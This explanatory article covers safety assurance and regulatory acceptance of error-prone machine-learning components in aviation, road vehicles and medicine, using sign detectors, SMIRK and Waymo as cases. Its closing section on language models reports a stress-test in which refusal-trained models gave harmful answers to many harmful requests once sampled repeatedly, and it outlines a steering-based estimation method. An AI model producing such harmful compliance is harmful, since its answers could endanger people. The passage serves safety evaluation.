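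| | Correct output | Wrong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 9,506 | 40 | 9,546 |
| Blocked | 294 | 160 | 454 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The monitor removes four fifths of the errors, but almost two thirds of the outputs it blocks are correct. Zoppi and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. If the classifier improves and the monitor stays the same, a larger share of the blocked outputs will be correct.

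The average figure may not apply to the failure mode that worries the team. Many monitors rely on the network's confidence, and Zoppi and colleagues point out that networks can be highly confident and wrong, especially on inputs far from their training data. A monitor that catches 80 percent of all errors might catch none of the errors caused by grass.

Missed objects cause a further difficulty, because a network that detects nothing gives no output to check, so the monitor needs another reason to expect a detection. Durand and colleagues' monitor checks, among other things, whether the runway in the image is the expected one, whether its corners are geometrically plausible and whether the estimated position has jumped. During an approach, the expected runway is known, so the monitor can treat a failure to detect it as a fault. On a taxiway, the map of signs would show which signs to expect.

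The rest of the system must also have a safe fallback for when the classifier gives no output. A train can stop, and railway systems already treat a component that stops sending messages as faulty. Zoppi and colleagues note that aerospace systems can't just stop, so they have to carry on without the output. Durand and colleagues' aircraft must then rely on its other navigation sources, and the safety assessment has to cover flying on those alone.

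### Relying on people

Hawkins and colleagues allow a safety argument to rely on a person for oversight or as a fallback, but they require it to consider human factors such as automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. These factors matter more as the system improves and its failures become rarer. If the braking component just meets its limit of one unconfirmed sign in 5,000, and each flight has two signs, a failure occurs about once in 2,500 flights. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year would see one about every six years, which is too rarely to stay practised at catching it.

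Handing over to the pilot also takes time. The braking example allows three seconds for the pilot to react, during which the aircraft rolls 46 metres. If a monitor detects a problem only at the last moment, the pilot has no time to act on the alarm.

The team also risks counting the same protection twice. The assessment of the braking system rates a missing alert as minor because pilots already watch for signs. If the team then names the pilot as the remedy for signs behind grass, it relies on the pilot both to justify the generous limit on missing alerts and to meet it.

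Warning the user takes even less work, and it can help when the user can recognise the condition and respond to it. A pilot who knows that the detector is weak in fog can taxi more slowly. A warning about signs covered by grass is less useful to a pilot at an unfamiliar airport, who may not know that a sign is there, but the airport's ground staff could act on it by cutting the grass.

### Accepting the risk

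Some failure modes are harmless enough to leave alone. The misses on distant signs in fog, for example, probably only delay detection slightly. The team still needs evidence that the detector does find these signs later. It found all 80 of the closer signs in fog, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3.7 percent, but those were not the same signs seen again from closer up. Recordings of complete approaches in fog would be much better evidence.

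According to Hawkins and colleagues, the criterion for an acceptable risk can come from comparison with an existing system, from safety standards or from people who know the setting well. The team should set the criterion before looking at the failure mode, because afterwards it can make almost any remaining risk look acceptable.

### Putting a known failure mode into a safety case

The signs behind grass can enter a safety case as numbers. In the earlier test, 24 of 599 signs were partly covered, or about 4 percent, and the detector missed three of the 24. That is 12.5 percent, with a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 29 percent. Suppose that a covered sign the detector misses once stays missed for the whole approach, that mowing would reduce the share of covered signs to 0.1 percent, and that a monitor using the airport map catches 90 percent of the misses that remain:

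| Measures in place | Failures per sign, using the estimate | Failures per sign, using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5×10⁻³ | 1.2×10⁻² |
| Mowing | 1.3×10⁻⁴ | 2.9×10⁻⁴ |
| Mowing and map monitor | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | 2.9×10⁻⁵ |

Mowing alone seems to be enough to meet the braking system's limit of 2×10⁻⁴ if the team uses the estimate, but not if it uses the bound. The limit also has to cover every other failure mode, so the team needs the monitor or more test images of covered signs.

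Each number needs its own evidence. Inspection records can support the 0.1 percent, as long as the airports keep inspecting. To show that the monitor catches at least 90 percent of misses, the team needs 29 missed signs, and the monitor must catch all of them. At a miss rate of 12.5 percent, the team would have to photograph about 230 covered signs to find 29 that are missed.

AMLAS, the method set out by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, organises such evidence for a whole learned component. It has six stages:

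1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements that engineers can test on a model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the finished model on data that had no part in its development.
6. Install the component in the system and test the two together.

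At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template that connects a claim to its evidence and records the assumptions and compromises. The completed templates form the safety case for the component. If the team finds a failure mode in stage 5, it may go back to collect data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirements. If the failure mode remains, the team records it in a log of erroneous behaviour in stage 6, so that engineers can design the rest of the system to handle it.

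AMLAS takes the acceptable risk and the system's safety requirements as given. A component can therefore have a complete and well-supported AMLAS case and still be unsafe in a particular car, if the requirements for that car are wrong.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS from start to finish for SMIRK, an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. They published the software, the data and the whole safety case. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

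SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and a monitor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake.

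The hazard analysis for SMIRK considered both missed pedestrians and false alarms. A miss may kill someone, but the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing if SMIRK brakes hard for no reason, so the limits are much stricter for false alarms than for misses.

Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The people in them were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in the development data. The test also included cubes and pyramids, which the car should not brake for.

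| | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone made too many false alarms. The monitor fixed this and rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected many pedestrians. For each false alarm the monitor prevented within 80 metres, SMIRK missed a pedestrian in about nine more images. Each pedestrian the monitor wrongly rejects raises the miss rate, because a blocked detection has the same effect as no detection. Some of the false alarms were also not dangerous, because the test counts a detection as false if the box around a real pedestrian is badly placed, even though braking would be right.

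The last row has two limits because the paper's list of requirements allows such runs in 1 percent of cases, but its results use 3 percent. With the monitor, SMIRK meets only the 3 percent limit.

That row also shows how far misses depend on each other. If the network's misses were independent, two or more in a run of five would occur about once in 57,000 runs. They occurred about once in 760 runs, or 75 times as often.

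Most of the monitor's mistakes also involved one person, the construction worker. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were in images of men, and he was the only man in the test data. The monitor presumably rejected him because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. All the extra misses happened within 50 metres. The simulator ran the same scenarios with each figure, so about 30,700 images within that distance should show the worker. His miss rate there would be at least 8 percent, above the limit of 7 percent.

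Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the hardest case, and found a miss rate of 0.8 percent within 50 metres. Their log of erroneous behaviour lists distant children, people partly outside the picture, and the monitor's poor performance at close range, which is why SMIRK switches the monitor off within 10 metres. The log doesn't list the construction worker, a failure mode that was in the published tables but was obscured by an average over three people.

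It could matter a lot in use, because SMIRK never re-evaluates an object that the monitor has rejected. One false rejection of the worker would prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

The tests of the complete system didn't reveal this. Borg and colleagues ran 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away and the car couldn't stop in time. Four of the scenarios involved the construction worker, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate of more than 50 percent.

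Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their simulated data. The scenes vary little apart from moving clouds, and nothing unscripted appears on the road. The false alarm rate therefore covers only cubes and pyramids, and doesn't show how SMIRK would respond to a deer or a road sign. All the simulated people also share one radar signature, so the tests can't show whether radar would detect a child as reliably as an adult.

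### Good averages and closed lanes

Field data can show whether a system makes the errors its developers expected. The driverless taxi company Waymo has one of the largest such records, covering more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries over that distance than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo also puts the difference at 841 fewer injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Together, these figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

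That difference is too large to be luck. Independent researchers, who counted crashes differently, also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that they found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for people.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and, on November 11, barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

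The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo, so they don't add to the count of injury crashes. But a car that enters a closed lane is dangerous when workers are there, and injury records will show this failure mode only after someone is hurt.

Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it offered passengers rides there in November 2025. Earlier incidents of the same kind led to a first restriction on those rides in May 2026. The company then made corrective changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July. California's regulator says the cars kept entering active construction zones despite the changes.

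Showing that a correction works takes many closures. If Waymo's cars had been entering one closure in 1,000 (an invented rate), they would need to pass about 3,000 closures without an error to show that the new rate is lower. Ordinary freeway miles add little evidence, because few of them contain a closure.

California's remedy is to narrow the operational design domain of Waymo's cars, and the restriction covers much more than the failure mode. A rule that kept the cars out of construction zones would be of little use, because the cars fail to respond to those zones. The regulator could only exclude a place that the cars reliably recognise, so it excluded the whole freeway. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

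Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 270 million miles were therefore driven by earlier versions, which also makes the mileage weaker evidence about the current one. Reimer also thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their systems' limitations, which is a reason to warn users even when a warning can't prevent the failure.

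### Updating the error rate for each situation

A single crash rate can't show a weakness at construction closures, but separate records for each situation could. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for keeping them. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts the model's successes *r* and failures *s* in each. If all success rates seem equally plausible at the start, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty are

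$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Each new observation changes the estimate for its own situation and reduces the uncertainty there. To get an overall figure, the method weights the situations by how often they occur, and it includes their uncertainty in the result.

The data could come from a model running in shadow mode, in which the car records the model's outputs but doesn't act on them. Herd and colleagues have not yet used records from a fleet. They tried the method on 5,000 simulated cycles, where it recovered the failure rates they had built in, and on a public collection of driving images. The results for detecting people in those images were:

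| Situation | People shown | Detected | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.08 |

The 22 people in fog hardly affect the overall figure. Herd and colleagues would also use the separate estimates to decide what to do. They would improve the model where the success rate is low and the uncertainty is small, and test it more before using it where the rate looks adequate but the uncertainty is large.

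They place fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which seems too generous. The detector found five of 22 people, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 45 percent. Even the upper end is far below the overall rate, which is reason enough to restrict the detector in fog while the team collects more data. The interval assumes that the 22 people are independent, but some of them may appear in the same photograph.

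The car's sensors can't always identify the situation with certainty. If they put the probability of fog at 80 percent and the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather. This is a sensible way to divide one observation, but over many observations it makes the failure rates in different situations look more similar than they are. Suppose there is fog half the time, and the sensors always give either fog or clear weather a probability of 80 percent and are right 80 percent of the time. A detector that misses 30 percent of people in fog and 1 percent in clear weather would then appear to miss about 21 and 10 percent.

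Herd and colleagues found the same effect when they deliberately counted some clear-weather results as fog results. The estimate for fog rose most because fog had the least data of its own to outweigh the mistake.

The problem is worst when the model's error and the car's misjudgment of the situation have the same cause. A car that doesn't recognise a construction closure would record its drive through the cones as ordinary freeway driving, and probably as a success. To correct the record, someone has to learn from a source outside the car, such as the road authority's roadworks schedule, that the lane was closed.

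## What do regulators and standards accept today?

Regulators do approve products whose models make errors, as the FDA did with IDx-DR in 2018. Their rules and guidance hardly ever state a permitted error rate, so applicants have to derive one from the hazards, or propose one and defend it. Much of what tells them how to do this has no legal force yet:

| Text | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Aviation, Europe | Guidance |
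| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Aviation, Europe | Proposed specifications |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Aviation, Europe | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation, international | Unpublished draft standard |
| ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Road vehicles | Binding in countries that apply it |
| FDA guidance on AI in device software | Medicine, United States | Non-binding |
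| AI Act | Many products, European Union | Law, with duties phased in |

### Learning assurance in Europe

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA set out what it expects from applicants until formal rules exist. It can apply the paper to individual projects, but following it doesn't guarantee approval. The main idea is learning assurance, which is planned and documented work to show two things. The applicant must show that the developers have found and corrected mistakes in the learning process, such as wrong labels or gaps in the training data, and that the model performs as required on new inputs. The model may still give some wrong outputs, as long as it reaches the specified level of performance.

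Nobody calculates a failure probability for ordinary software, but if the safety assessment of a learned model is quantitative, EASA requires the applicant to conservatively estimate the probability of each failure mode. That presumably means using an upper confidence bound instead of the measured error rate. The risk should be no higher than with an equivalent system that doesn't use machine learning. EASA acknowledges that connecting a model's probabilities to a safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

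The paper gives an example of making the connection. The applicant lists the ways the model can fail, such as missing a sign or reporting one that isn't there, and chooses metrics with provisional thresholds. The applicant adds a margin, because the model may do worse in use than in development, and converts the result into a probability for each failure mode. The next step is to work out how the rest of the system changes that probability, for example by voting over twelve images. Finally, the applicant studies where errors are unusually frequent, describes those regions of the operational design domain, and proposes restrictions or changes to the system's architecture.

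That last step amounts to failure-mode analysis, but EASA offers it as one possible approach, and mainly for errors on the training and validation data. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA tells applicants to analyse errors on the training set to find systematic ones. Those errors are the least representative of errors in use, because the network has already learned from the training images.

For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. This is a much weaker condition than the one in Xwing's framework, which requires separate flights. EASA expects stricter independence for more critical applications but leaves the details to the applicant. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data for situations such as the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if they change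 the data or the training after a poor result.

The applicant also has to evaluate the model on every pair of operating parameters. In the invented test of 600 sign images, this would have revealed the weakness in fog at 14 to 16 metres, because weather and distance form a pair, but not the problem of tall grass in front of some signs, because nobody had recorded the grass. EASA also wants applicants to reassess the operational design domain near the end of the project. They could add grass length to the parameters then, but only if someone has looked at the signs the model missed.

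EASA requires applicants to provide a bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data. It allows them to get this bound from a large test set, because bounds based on a large network's complexity are often too loose.

If an applicant can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, changes to the system's architecture can make up for some of the shortfall, but not for an incomplete safety assessment. Once the system is in service, the company has to record data, compare performance with preset thresholds, and check that conditions still match the assumptions in the safety assessment.

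### The exclusion of levels A and B

EASA will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, because it says there is little experience of using the guidance and no accepted way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Dmitriev and colleagues considered three uses for their sign classifier. The pilot display (level D) and the safety monitor (level C) would be eligible, but autonomous taxiing (level A or B) would not. Components that learn from unlabelled data face a stricter limit of level D.

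In conventional systems, engineers can often assign two parts a lower assurance level if each backs up the other. EASA doesn't allow this inside a learned component. The restriction makes sense, because networks trained on the same data may share a weakness. Applicants who rely on redundancy elsewhere in the system have to check that the redundant parts' errors are uncorrelated.

The boundary between levels B and C is also roughly where testing stops being practical. The table shows the usual limits for large aeroplanes, and how many hours of testing without a failure would support each of them with 95 percent confidence:

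| Level | Severity of failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect the hours needed for level C in one year, but would need a century for level B. Assurance levels are not failure rates, and EASA doesn't give this arithmetic as the reason for its limit. EASA has promised to revisit the limit as experience grows, but the arithmetic suggests that more experience of the same kind won't be enough. Learned components could reach level B only with other kinds of evidence, or in systems with backups good enough to justify a weaker target.

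### From guidance to rules

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements of the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07 to other aviation authorities as a proposal.

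The proposal keeps the cautious limits of the 2024 guidance. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would initially cap how critical a learned system may be and forbid learning during operation. Developers could update a model only offline and through a controlled change process. They would have to keep their data sets independent, define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit that, taken literally, would rule out most of the networks EASA's guidance covers. It told Halldale that "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

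Britain's rules have the same gap. The Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* finds that the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning systems. A special condition is an extra requirement that an authority writes for a novel feature.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation, where the person in charge is remote or absent. Having no pilot on board weakens the common safety argument that pilots will notice what the model misses. For example, Pai's assessment of the braking system rated a missed alert as minor because pilots are already looking out for signs. With nobody on board, the same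 miss could be far more serious, and the network might then need an assurance level that EASA does not yet accept.

### Six characteristics in the United States

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. The FAA prefers to learn from real projects before it writes general rules. It applies its existing regulations and settles new questions with each applicant in an issue paper, which records how a novel feature can comply. It wants to start with less critical functions and with models that stop learning before they enter service.

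At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model:

- **Precision:** how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data used to build the model.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does with inputs inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended).
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions in use.
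- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good the model's output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each of these and to show that the deployed system meets them. The third item explicitly allows for model errors. This item is close to generalisation error, and an upper confidence bound from a certification set would be natural evidence for it.

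The list doesn't include failure modes. Missing a sign behind grass would count towards the expected error in the same way as a miss with no pattern. It wouldn't count as unintended behaviour under the FAA's definition, since taxiway signs at the listed airports are inside the operational design domain. An applicant who thinks of the grass could address it under data completeness.

### The cruise-level adviser

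The first case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is deliberately easy. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer and Cofer's employer, built a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, Collins and the FAA put the function at level D.

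Collins started with a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, its training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment. The network must meet the usual assurance requirements even though it is only one part of a larger program. Collins must still provide the agreed evidence for each product.

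The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but it is a poor guide to how they would handle one that reads signs in camera images, because no accurate calculation exists for that task. Collins's network imitates an algorithm, so Collins could presumably calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as it wanted. If the algorithm took one second per input, three million comparisons would take 35 days. If none of them showed an unacceptable difference, the error rate would be below 10⁻⁶ with 95 percent confidence, provided the inputs resembled those in use. EASA makes an exception for such models by allowing their test data to come entirely from the accurate calculation they replace.

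### Process or product

Manufacturers want one standard that both authorities accept, like DO-178C for software. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International are writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first version covers only models that learn offline from labelled data, at level C or below, according to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

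The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot drew roughly 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* moved the target to the third quarter. The page for *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group responsible, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The delay also affects the European rules, because EASA refers to the draft in NPA 2025-07.

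The FAA's more basic concern, Bezzecchi and colleagues report, is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The committee's presentation describes the draft as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". So the two sides differ mainly over how much weight to give performance.

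The FAA has a good argument for testing the finished product. Suppose two manufacturers fully comply with the same standard, but both collect their training images in winter because nobody listed grass length as a condition. Their records will be in order, but both detectors will miss signs covered by grass in July. Only testing the finished detectors on summer images would reveal this.

A test score means little without records of the process behind it. An authority has to know whether the developers had seen the test images, who checked the labels and how many earlier models had failed the same test. It also has to know whether the tested model is the one on the aircraft. Developers train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much more limited hardware, which can change its outputs slightly. EASA therefore asks applicants to repeat the performance test on the converted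 model. Bezzecchi and colleagues associate EASA with standards and processes, but this requirement produces evidence about the product.

At levels C and D, an authority can reasonably insist on both kinds of evidence, because enough test data can be collected. The disagreement will matter more at levels A and B, where testing can't demonstrate the required rates and an authority would have to rely more heavily on the process. Decades of safe flying justify this for ordinary software, but learned models have no comparable record. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's research repository, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. That goes further than the FAA, which prefers to work within its existing framework where it can.

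### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, although manufacturers can use them to support a case for approval. ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the acceptance criterion, which doesn't have to be a number. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, data management, analysis of the model's insufficiencies, testing, an assurance argument and monitoring in use, but it doesn't set a permitted error rate either.

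UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it, covers systems that take over driving in a motorway lane, originally at up to 60 kilometres per hour and later at up to 130. Such a system must be free of unreasonable risk and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, the regulation describes a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.

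This standard applies to each situation separately, so a system that has half as many crashes as people do would still violate it by causing one crash that the model driver would have avoided. Compliance depends on the behaviour of the whole car, which is assessed through track tests, drives on public roads and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. How often a network misses a vehicle in a single image matters only if the misses lead to unsafe driving.

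Member countries were due to vote in June 2026 on a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case, an audited safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. The United States doesn't take part in this approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states such as California control where driverless cars may operate.

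### Medical devices

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the law some other way. In draft guidance from January 2025 on devices with AI-enabled software, the agency asks for test data independent of the development data, results with confidence intervals, and separate results for relevant groups of patients. The labelling should tell users how well the device performed and describe its known limitations, which can include any remaining failure modes the company has found.

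The FDA also authorises planned changes in advance, under guidance it finalised in December 2024. A company submits a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company doesn't need a new application to release changes that follow the plan. Aviation has no equivalent for learned models yet.

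How well such a plan protects patients depends on its test criteria. Suppose one in ten patients with a disease has an unusual form of it (the numbers are invented). Retraining lowers the device's sensitivity from 85 to 40 percent for these patients and raises it from 87 to 92 percent for the others, so overall sensitivity stays at 86.8 percent. A plan that sets only an overall minimum would allow the release, even though the new version misses four times as many patients with the unusual form. A separate minimum for that group would prevent the release, but the company would need to know that the group mattered in order to set one.

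Regulators from several countries are working on common guidance through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers a device from planning to withdrawal, with sections on risk, validation, monitoring and real-world performance, and appendices on evaluation metrics and what the labelling should contain. The draft builds on principles for good machine learning practice that IMDRF published in 2025.

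### The European AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 9, a provider must reduce the risks until it can judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. Article 10 requires data sets, including test sets, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use.

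The Act therefore permits errors but does not set an acceptable error rate. A provider that declares 95 percent accuracy is also declaring a 5 percent error rate, and has to argue that this is appropriate for the intended use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, such as fog if the model performs worse in it.

Most of these articles don't apply directly to aircraft and cars. The Act instead amends the laws for those products so that new technical rules must take its requirements into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. For many medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 applies alongside the existing device rules.

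Under the original EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Overall scores and failure modes

Every field requires some measure of overall performance. The requirements differ more in what an applicant has to find out about the errors behind it:

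| Field | Overall performance | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Europe | Metrics tied to the safety assessment, with a margin | A list of failure modes, with a probability for each if the assessment is quantitative |
| Aviation, United States | Expected error of the deployed model | No separate requirement among the six characteristics |
| Road vehicles | An acceptance criterion, or no preventable collisions | Conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour |
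| Medicine, United States | Accuracy measures with confidence intervals | Results for groups of patients, and known limitations in the labelling |
| AI Act | Declared accuracy | Circumstances that could affect accuracy |

EASA's requirement is the most demanding on paper, because applicants must give a probability for each failure mode, which can go straight into a safety assessment. But an applicant can meet it with a very short list of failure modes, such as "missed sign" and "false alarm", that doesn't mention the conditions in which the errors occur. The car standards cover these conditions better. ISO 21448 requires engineers to ask what triggers dangerous behaviour and how likely it is that some triggers remain unknown.

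Medical guidance protects groups of people most directly, because it asks for separate results for each group. The groups are usually defined by information a hospital already holds, such as age, sex, disease severity and type of scanner. The network that looked for collapsed lungs could have performed well on each of these groups and still failed on patients without a chest drain. Its developers would have learned about the drains only by looking at the X-rays where it missed a collapsed lung, as the radiologist did. EASA comes closest to asking for this when it suggests starting from the places where errors are frequent, but only as one step in an optional example.

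## Can the same approach work for general-purpose models?

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and answers whatever a user types. An agent is a language model that can also act, such as by running programs or using websites. The methods for testing a sign detector work fairly well when a company uses such a model for one narrow task, but they mostly fail when anyone may use the model for anything. An open-ended model has no fixed operational design domain, so nobody knows how often each kind of input will occur. It may answer the same question differently each time, and another model often has to judge whether the answer is acceptable. People also use these models so much that even very rare errors happen every day.

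### A thousand harmful answers a day

If one answer in a million is harmful and a service gives a billion answers a day, it gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. That may be tolerable if the answers are only rude, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon. A team can show that the rate is below one in a million by collecting three million independent answers, none of them harmful. If the target is at most one harmful answer a year, the rate has to be below one in 365 billion, and the test would need about 1.1 trillion answers, as many as the service gives in three years.

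Testing a model once on each request can miss most of the requests that it sometimes answers harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

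An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers per request, even a tiny error rate matters. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if the model never complies. This judge probably made errors less often than that, since it flagged Olmo's answers to so few requests.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such rates from fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This is importance sampling, as in the runway simulator, and it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording may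 not hold for another.

### Right once, or right every time

Easy questions have the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

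The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single tries right, but averaged only 86 percent on whole families. The table compares some of the results with what independent errors would produce:

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
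| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did better than the figures in the last column because they tend to get the same questions wrong each time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9 percent chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries, barely higher than its chance on one try. Asking it several times and taking a majority vote would therefore hardly help, just as more images don't help when grass covers a sign.

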